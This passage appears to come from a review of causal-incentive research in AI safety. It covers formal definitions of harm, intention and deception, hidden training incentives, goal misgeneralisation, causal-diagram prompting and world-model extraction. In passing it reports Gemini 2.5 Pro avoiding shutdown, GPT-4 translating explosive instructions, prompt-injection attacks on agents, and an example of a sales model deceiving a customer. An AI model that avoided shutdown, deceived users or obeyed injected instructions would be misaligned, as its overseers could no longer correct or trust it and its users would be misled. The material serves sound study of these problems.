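The two definitions give different results in several cases. In one, from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, because it compares the action with itself. Richens and colleagues reply in an appendix to *Counterfactual harm* that the default is only a baseline, and that the natural baseline for this question is no treatment.

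The same appendix gives counterexamples to the rival definition from Beckers and colleagues. In one, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to rescue him. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier, but a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. The officer's choice seems to have done no harm, because the soldier dies either way. By the definition, however, the officer harmed the soldier, and even strictly harmed him, because a rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire. In another, a thief takes money from Bob and a friend replaces it. By the same definition, the theft was harmless because Bob ends up at his default level.

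Beckers and colleagues developed a numerical measure in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) which, as Richens and colleagues describe it, compares each outcome with the best one that any alternative could have produced. By that standard treatment 1 is harmful too, because some patients die who would have survived with treatment 2. If resistance to treatment 1, the allergy and natural recovery are independent, the figures above give both treatments a plain average harm of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the measure no longer distinguishes them.

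Most of these arguments rely on intuitions about odd cases, and intuitions can conflict even when the causal model is the same. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to prevent Eve from stealing $2. In a second case, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The same equations describe both cases, but many people would say Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues use the path-specific formula for the theft and the ordinary one for the shooting. So neither definition gives an answer until someone decides which comparison matters.

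### Intention

Intention matters for the shooting because Alice fired in order to prevent the torture. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose roughly that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted as they did had the action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this into a definition for AI systems. A system that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if, for some alternative policy π̂,

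E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y set to its values under π]

and no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. In other words, if the outcomes were guaranteed, the alternative would be at least as good.

For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money is worth 10 to him and the garage 4, he gains 6 from the fire. If the insurer paid regardless, he would gain 10 without the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed regardless, he would still gain nothing without the fire, so he would still prefer to burn the garage. The loss of the car was therefore a side effect, even if Bob foresaw it.

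The definition uses sets because people can have several reasons at once. Suppose a donation costs Alice 1 and brings three results worth 2 each to her: it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. Donating is then worth 5 to her. It also puts her on a mailing list, which she doesn't care about. If one or two of the three results were guaranteed whether or not she donated, she would still donate, because keeping the money would be worth only 2 or 4. If all three were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 6, so she would keep it. She therefore intends all three results but not the mailing list.

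The definition also limits the guarantee to the circumstances where it is needed. If someone falls asleep with a video app running, the app's recommender gets its reward for watch time whatever it recommended, so it didn't intend that watch time. According to Ward and colleagues, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definition gets this wrong because it counts only the best possible outcomes as intended, and these can include outcomes that the system can't influence.

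Ward and colleagues prove that a graph allows an agent to intend to influence a variable exactly when it allows an instrumental control incentive on that variable, which requires a path from the decision through the variable to a utility. For particular probabilities, though, an agent can have the incentive without the intention. The website's political posts polarise users, which raises the chance of a click on those posts from 0.4 to 0.7, compared with 0.5 for apolitical posts. The website therefore has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions. But if users were going to become polarised anyway, apolitical posts would still get only 0.5, so the website would still do better with political posts. This means it doesn't intend to polarise users. Adding clicks to the set of guaranteed outcomes doesn't change this, because guaranteeing clicks alone would already make apolitical posts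 just as good.

This result is hard to accept, because without polarisation the website would have chosen apolitical posts, by 0.5 to 0.4. The definition doesn't use the 0.4 figure, so it can miss a means that is useful only when combined with the chosen action. An auditor looking for manipulation would do well to check for instrumental control incentives too.

### Testing for intention

An evaluator often doesn't know a system's utility or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore give a version of the definition based on behaviour, in which the evaluator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the system chooses optimally under every intervention and picks its original policy over an alternative only when the original is strictly better.

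They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests that it was trying to get the coin.

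Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it gave hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but not when the user mentioned an apple. In another conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change meant that, by the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

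A third example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made the model recognise the text, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence would have done more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. All the examples are illustrative conversations without rates over repeated runs, so they show how to apply the definition more than what GPT-4 tended to intend.

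One version of Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment happened to include a similar intervention, because the shutdown request came after the maths was finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in that version, as the test would predict if its aim in avoiding shutdown elsewhere was to finish the maths.

### Deception

Ward, Toni and colleagues proposed a definition of deception in 2023 that builds on intention. A system deceives someone about a claim if four things hold:

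- The person believes the claim.
- The claim is false.
- The system doesn't believe it.
- The system intentionally caused the person to believe it.

The third condition excludes honest mistakes, and the fourth excludes false beliefs that arise as side effects.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the approach with a game between a defender, who is usually strong but occasionally weak, and a potential attacker. The defender knows its own strength and can defend or retreat. The attacker sees only the defender's choice and attacks if the defender retreats.

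This example uses invented payoffs to illustrate the definition. Suppose the defender is weak 10% of the time, and the attacker gains 1 by attacking a weak defender and loses 1 by attacking a strong one. If the defender always defends, an attack is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so the attacker stays away. For a weak defender, avoiding an attack is worth 2 and retreating saves 1. Defending is worth 2, while retreating is worth only 1 because it leads to an attack. If the attacker were certain to stay away, retreating would be worth 3, so the weak defender defends in order to prevent the attack.

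The definitions in this line of work refer only to behaviour, so believing a claim has to mean something like acting as one would if it were true. The attacker acts as if the defender is strong, and so believes it in this sense. If the defender is weak and knows it, the defender's action deceives the attacker. The same action isn't deceptive when the defender is strong, because the attacker's belief is then true.

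This is a broad notion of belief. Before the game, the attacker thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender is strong. The attacker still thinks so afterwards, because a defender who always defends reveals nothing about its strength. The defender deceives the attacker by withholding a signal that an honest defender would have sent.

Suppose a language model working as a sales assistant falsely tells a customer that a laptop's battery lasts 12 hours. An evaluator could tell the model that the customer has already bought the laptop. If the claim then changes, that is evidence that the model made it to get the sale. The hardest condition for deception to check is what the model believes. The evaluator could ask it to plan a working day around the same laptop. If it schedules a recharge after six hours, it probably doesn't believe its own claim.

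### What no experiment can observe

Statisticians such as Richardson and Robins, and Sarvet and Stensrud, object to definitions that compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a patient can't both receive a drug and go without it. Richens and colleagues accept that data alone can't settle such comparisons, and assume that the causal model is known.

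The objection applies to their own example. A trial of either treatment would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it. The harm is the share of patients who would survive without treatment and die with it. This share can't exceed the 50% who survive without treatment or the 20% who die with it, so it lies between 0 and 0.2 for both treatments. Anything more precise depends on an assumption:

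| What we assume | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the trial results | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Treatment never kills anyone who would have survived | 0 | 0 |
| Survival with and without treatment are independent | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The model of cures and allergies described above | 0 | 0.1 |

Knowing that treatment 2 kills 20% of patients through an allergy isn't enough to conclude that its harm is 0.1. The harm would be 0 if the allergy occurred only in people who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it occurred only in people who would otherwise have recovered.

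Bounds on harm can still be useful. A treatment after which only 1% of patients die can't have a harm above 0.01. If a treatment lowers survival from 80% to 50%, its harm is at least 0.3. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound in place of the unknown harm, which guarantees at least the intended degree of caution. But this can make the system too cautious. With an upper bound of 0.2, both treatments score 0.8 − 0.2λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. If λ is above 1.5, the system withholds both, including treatment 1, which saves 30 patients in every 100 and harms none.

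Better measurements can sometimes replace assumptions about counterfactuals. If doctors could test for the allergy before the trial, they would find that all allergic patients die with treatment 2 and half survive without it. The treatment therefore harms exactly half of them. Since nobody else dies with it, the overall harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Another option is to define harm by interventions alone. For example, a treatment could count as harmful to a recognisable group of patients if it lowers that group's average survival. A trial can test this directly. Neither treatment would count as harmful unless doctors had an allergy test, in which case treatment 2 would count as harmful to allergic patients and doctors could stop giving it to them.

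Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame also needs only the probabilities of outcomes under interventions. The blame for an outcome φ of action a, compared with an alternative a′, is

max{0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′))} × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

where N sets how much cost excuses. In one of their examples, six people will die unless someone pulls a lever, which would reduce the sixth person's chance of death to 0.2 but not help the other five. Someone who does nothing bears no blame for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. If pulling the lever had an extra cost of 3 and N were 10, the blame would fall to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

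These definitions can't distinguish the two treatments when nobody can identify allergic patients in advance. Whether this is a defect depends on why harm matters. The chance of survival is the same with either treatment, so a patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer one. Preferring treatment 1 makes sense only if it is worse for a doctor to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, which a trial can't establish.

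The objection is weaker when the system under study is a program. As Richens and colleagues note, counterfactuals can be measured directly in a simulation, because the random inputs are known. An evaluator can also rerun a language model with the same random numbers and a changed prompt, which helps with tests of intention. But the evaluator can't observe what would have happened to the person who read the model's answer if the answer had been different, so claims about harm to that person still need bounds or assumptions.

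## Do real systems behave as the diagrams predict?

The graph tests are theorems about systems that choose optimally in situations the diagram represents correctly. A trained system may choose badly or pursue something other than its stated utility, and the diagram may be missing an arrow. How much these problems matter depends on the kind of incentive.

Suppose no directed path runs from a website's posts through users' opinions to its score. Then the website can't affect its score by changing opinions, whatever policy it follows, so it has no instrumental control incentive even if its policy isn't optimal.

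Ruling out a response incentive shows only that some optimal policy ignores the variable. A system with little training data may respond to it anyway. In the grade predictor example, gender has no effect on grades, which have a standard deviation of about 10 points within a school. If the university has data on ten men and ten women from a school and predicts the average for each group, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 10 × √(2/10) ≈ 4.5 points between its predictions for men and women. With 1,000 of each, the typical gap is about 0.45 points.

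### Incentives that training finds

The training method also affects whether a system acts on an incentive. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, Q-learning left the off switch alone, although disabling it would have brought more reward. Training can also lead a system to act on an incentive that its designers thought they had excluded. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in systems that change their own future inputs, such as a recommender that drives away users who rarely click.

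For example, suppose a system can either take 1 point or give it up in each round, and giving it up adds 3 points to its reward in the next round. If training counts only the current round's reward, the system should always take the point, since its choice can't change what it gained from the last round. But suppose the engineers train many systems and keep copying the ones with the highest totals. Systems that always take the point average 1 per round, while systems that always give it up average about 3, so the copying favours those that give it up. In a recommender, giving up the point could mean showing someone a less popular article today because it will make them click more tomorrow.

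Krueger and colleagues tested systems on a task of this kind, modelled on the prisoner's dilemma. When they added meta-learning, an outer loop that adjusts the learning process, some systems began to act on the hidden incentive. Q-learning also sometimes did so. The researchers prevented this in the tests by moving the learners between environments, so that the learners didn't benefit from their own earlier influence. But in the recommender simulation by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, the same remedy eventually increased the drift in users' interests.

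A diagram of a single round, with no path from the action to later rewards, correctly describes what the inner learner gains. It does not capture the whole training process, which also chooses which learners to keep based on their total rewards. The modeller therefore has to include every part of training that selects between policies, even parts the engineers consider routine tuning.

### Learning the wrong goal

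In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. One example is the CoinRun agent, which was trained with the coin always at the far right.

Two diagrams fit this agent's training equally well, because every policy gets the same score in both. In one, the agent's utility comes from reaching the coin, and in the other it comes from reaching the right-hand end of the level. Even if the coin were somewhere else in 2% of training levels, an agent that ignored it and ran to the end could still succeed in the other 98%, so training would do little to teach it the difference.

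The diagram with the coin as utility correctly describes what the designers rewarded, but it mispredicts the agent's behavior once the coin moves. The graph tests can't detect the problem because they start from the utility specified in the diagram. Measures of goal-directedness can compare the two candidate utilities, but only if someone thinks of both and tests the agent on levels where they differ.

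### Errors in the diagram

A missing arrow is usually more dangerous than an extra one. The tests rule out an incentive when paths are absent, so a missing arrow can make a real incentive seem impossible. An extra arrow between ordinary variables can only cause a false alarm.

Information links are an exception. In the exercise app example, distance is useless to an app that already observes the step count. If the modeller draws a link from steps to advice but the phone's step counter is off, the test will wrongly rule out any value in distance, even though distance is the app's only source of information.

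A hidden common cause can have a similar effect. For example, clear weather might make people more active and also raise the phone's distance estimate by improving the satellite signal. The distance estimate would then give information about activity beyond what the steps give, and observing it could improve the advice. A diagram that omits the weather would rule out this improvement. But omitting a common cause that the decision doesn't affect can't hide an instrumental control incentive if the other arrows are right, because such a cause can't add a directed path from the decision to the utility.

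But the other arrows may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose half of a website's users are keen and click on any post with probability 0.6, while the rest click with probability 0.4. In the past, editors showed political posts to 80% of the keen users and 20% of the others. The click rate in the logs will be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for political posts and 0.44 for other posts, although the type of post makes no difference. Now suppose the editors had instead shown political posts to 20% of the keen users and 80% of the others, and political posts did raise everyone's chance of clicking by 0.12. Both kinds of post would then have a click rate of 0.56, and a modeller who relied on the logs might leave out a real arrow.

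*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives two conditions under which a prediction of what follows an action also predicts the action's effect. The first is that the actions were random or that no unmeasured variable affects both the action and the outcome. The second is that the data include every action of interest in every relevant situation. A website can meet the first condition by choosing posts at random for some of its users. Randomising a user's opinion is harder, and the arrow from opinion to clicks is the one that matters for manipulation.

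### Letting a language model draw the diagram

In causal influence prompting, an AI agent's language model draws a causal diagram for each task, because drawing them all by hand would be impractical for an agent that controls a phone or writes code. The model calls functions that add variables and arrows, marking its possible actions as decisions and outcomes such as "task completed" or "privacy violation" as utilities. A program checks the diagram for cycles and disconnected parts. The diagram then goes into the prompt as text, with instructions to find the current step in it and think through the consequences before acting. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

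*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* compares this with ordinary prompts and with prompts that tell the agent to consider safety. One of the benchmarks, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 cases in which an agent faces harmful code or a request to write some. The agents refused in the following percentages of cases:

| Language model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt | Causal diagram |
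|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8 | 30.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9 | 26.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

The method helped every model, but GPT-4o still successfully ran the harmful code in 41.8% of cases. All four models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

The improvement was larger on 35 risky phone tasks, where GPT-4o refused 80% with the diagram and 26% with the safety prompt. In one task, the user asked the agent to share their latest message, which contained a verification code. With the safety prompt, the agent said such information should not be shared and then shared it. With the diagram, it asked the user for consent first.

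Revising the diagram was essential for these tasks because many risks appeared only after the agent had started. In one task, the user told the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the friend's messages turned out to be about a theft. Without revisions, GPT-4o refused only 37.1% of the risky phone tasks. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, and some agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they stopped to ask for consent before reading text messages.

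The method also gave some protection against instructions that an attacker had hidden in messages or posts. GPT-4o resisted seven of ten such attacks with the diagram and one with the safety prompt. Qwen resisted three with either one. However, the attacker's text sometimes led Gemini and Qwen to add incorrect variables to the diagram.

These results support the method as a prompting technique, but they are weak evidence that the diagrams are correct. The automatic check would accept a backwards arrow as long as it created no cycle. The agents also don't apply the tests for incentives, and the main experiments don't include a control diagram with scrambled arrows. The benefit may come mostly from naming the possible harms and keeping the agents' attention on them.

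### Does causal structure help?

The role of the arrows is easier to test in an artificial environment where researchers know the true causes. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, generated seven random causal graphs, five with 10 variables and two with 20. In each graph, a planner considered six actions, predicted their effects over three steps, and rejected any that would push a certain variable above a safety threshold. If no action seemed safe, it did nothing.

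One planner made predictions with a causal model, which has a separate mechanism for each variable, learned arrows between variables, and actions that work as interventions. The other three used neural networks without this structure. The table shows each planner's rate of safety violations, scaled so that 0 is the rate for a planner using the true model and 1 is the rate for a planner that acts as if its actions change nothing. The training data included only actions that set one variable, so actions that set two were new to every planner.

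| Prediction model | 10 variables, familiar actions | 10 variables, new actions | 20 variables, familiar actions | 20 variables, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal, using variables it learned itself | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The first causal model recovered every arrow in all 15 runs with 10 variables. In those runs, its advantage on familiar actions was small enough to be due to chance, but its advantage on new actions was clearer. This fits the theory, since a model with separate mechanisms can combine what it has learned about each of two variables to predict the effect of changing both.

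The third row shows how much depends on the choice of variables. This model compressed its observations into internal variables. It treated an action on, for example, the third observed variable as an intervention on its own third variable, although nothing in training made the two correspond. The model still predicted one step ahead fairly well, but it predicted the effects of new interventions poorly.

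The experiments took place in a favourable setting, because the environments had the same kind of mechanisms as the causal model and the planner could observe every variable with only a little noise. They didn't involve language models. Madapathi also withdraws an earlier claim that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold. The model behind that claim had learned a graph with no arrows, and the task could be solved without predicting indirect effects.

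### How strong is an incentive?

Even a correct diagram shows only whether an incentive is possible, and Carey names this as one of the main limits of his work. Suppose that on one website, users click on political posts with probability 0.7 and apolitical posts with probability 0.5, and that the whole difference arises because political posts change users' opinions. On a second website, the same effect raises the probability by only 0.0002. The two websites have the same graph, so every graph test gives the same result for both.

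Training is more likely to teach a system to exploit a large incentive than a small one. Chance variation in clicks hides small differences, so a website needs to show each kind of post about 50 times to detect a difference of 0.2, and about 50 million times to detect a difference of 0.0002. A small website would probably never learn to exploit the smaller incentive, but one with billions of views could.

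A weak incentive can also lead to great harm, as when the forecasting system caused a run on a bank for a slightly higher expected score. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much the system gains and how much others lose, and the graph doesn't show either.

An incentive's strength is hard to measure because the definitions rely on nested counterfactuals, which experiments often can't determine. Carey suggests adding assumptions about independence or replacing the definitions with ones that are easier to test.

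Carey notes that few researchers have used incentive concepts in practical experiments. One reason is that methods such as path-specific objectives need causal knowledge that developers rarely have. Most advanced systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. He recommends starting from a safety problem and using the graph tests where they help, instead of developing the tests first and then looking for applications.

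### Must a capable system know the causes?

Designers wouldn't have to find all this causal knowledge themselves if they could get it from the system, and there is reason to think a sufficiently capable system must have it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure.

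Suppose an agent bets on whether the grass is healthy after someone switches the sprinkler on by hand. In the original garden, where the sprinkler causes the grass to thrive, the grass will be healthy with probability 0.9, so the agent should bet on healthy grass. In the garden where a sensor runs the sprinkler whenever the grass looks healthy, switching it on by hand doesn't affect the grass, and the probability stays at 0.5. An agent that does as well as possible after every such change has to treat the two gardens differently, even though their data were the same before anyone intervened.

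An observer can also infer the probabilities from the agent's bets. Suppose the sprinkler is on in the original garden and someone replaces the grass with dead turf on a fraction m of days. The grass is then healthy with probability 0.9(1 − m), so an optimal agent stops betting on healthy grass when m passes 4/9, where this probability falls below 0.5. An observer who saw the switch at 4/9 could calculate the original probability as 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

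In this example, the bet doesn't affect the grass. The 2024 theorem likewise covers only tasks where the decision affects nothing but the utility. In 2025, Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended it to tasks where actions also change other variables, such as when the posts a recommender system shows change people's opinions.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents that stay in one environment but can pursue many goals. The environment is an MDP without rewards, with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can observe the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

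Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The extraction method asks the agent to choose between two goals. For example, a button might open a door 70% of the time. The agent must press it ten times, and its goal can be for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times. Its actions show which goal it chose. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, succeeding 65% of the time. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, succeeding 62% of the time. An optimal agent therefore switches goals at 7, and an observer can infer from this that the door opens between 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, the range would be only about one percentage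 point wide. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which widens the range.

The formula shows how competent an agent must be for the method to work. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 for goals of depth 51 and 0.03 for goals of depth 501. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.007 at depth 51 and 0.002 at depth 501. Both errors are larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the conditions without knowing that a rare accident is possible.

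Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be extracted from an optimal agent whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work. The guarantee may therefore not cover systems trained to look only one step ahead for safety, as in MONA.

An experiment tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those given longer records could achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the models extracted from them. The models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula.

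### What the extracted model leaves out

The extracted model gives the probability of each next state, but not always the arrows between variables that change at the same time. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly for any of these goals without knowing which of two such variables causes the other. This is a serious gap for analysing incentives, because two models with the same probabilities can imply different incentives, as in the earlier example of posts, opinions and clicks. An agent that also copes with changes to the environment needs to know the direction of causation too.

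Carey makes two objections to relying on the 2024 theorem. Real systems can't respond well to every possible change, so they don't always have a causal model. Even if a system has one, it may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or modify it. He suggests testing whether advanced systems contain such models, as researchers have done with systems that play chess and Othello.

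The 2025 method partly answers the second objection, because it needs only the agent's choices and no access to its weights. But it has other practical problems. Even the small test environment has 2,000 transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 20), many of them zero, and an environment described by 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion states. Knowing δ also requires knowing how often the best possible agent would succeed, which is hard to determine without a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues call for methods that work at a larger scale and in more realistic environments, including those with hidden variables.

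They also describe a variant that is more useful for predicting what a mistaken agent will do. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, the same method recovers that model, even if it is wrong. Both versions show that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

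Evaluators usually have only records of what a system did in familiar conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what these records imply about the system's choices in unfamiliar conditions. The paper assumes that the system maximises its expected utility according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the familiar conditions.

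Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure affects recovery, and 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Among these patients, half recover with A and all recover with B. Among the other 60%, a third recover whichever treatment they get. The hospital then plans to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure.

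We can't be sure that the system will choose B, even though B looks like the obvious choice. The patients who had healthy blood pressure without the drug may differ in other ways from those who didn't, and the records don't show how the second group would respond to each treatment once the drug had changed their blood pressure. With the drug, B cures between 40% and 100% of all patients and A cures between 20% and 80%, so B's advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues give one causal model in which B cures 80% and A 20%, and another in which A cures 80% and B 40%. Both models fit the records perfectly, and the system could have learned either.

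For a yes-or-no outcome like this one, we can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P(recovery and Z=z | do(d)) + P(no recovery and Z=z | do(d*)) > 1

where Z is the variable that someone will set and z is its new value. Here the sum for B over A is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which isn't enough. If 80% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The system would then certainly choose B. Prediction works best when the new conditions were already common in the old ones.

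Bellot and colleagues prove that their general version of this condition is exact, meaning that whenever it fails for a decision, some causal model fits the records and makes that decision the best one. If the system has no information about the change except that it involves blood pressure, the records cannot rule out any decision, whatever they contain. Records from several environments can narrow the range of possible decisions, because the system's model has to fit all the records.

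This result is compatible with the theorem about robust agents. An agent that also chose well for patients on the new drug would have to know which treatment was better for them. Until someone tests the agent in this result on such patients, we can't tell from its past behaviour whether it knows this.

Some of a system's beliefs are even less accessible. Suppose 60% of the people in one group have a good outcome after a decision. The system might believe that the same people would have had a good outcome anywhere between 0% and 100% of the time had they belonged to another group. Its behaviour is consistent with all of these beliefs, so an auditor can't tell from that behaviour whether the system's own model implies that the decision is counterfactually fair.

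The analysis can also allow for goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the medical system has learned to pursue its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of patients who recover as healthy. The lower limit on B's advantage by that measure then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nothing is known about how closely the learned goal follows the intended one, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the records no longer rule anything out.
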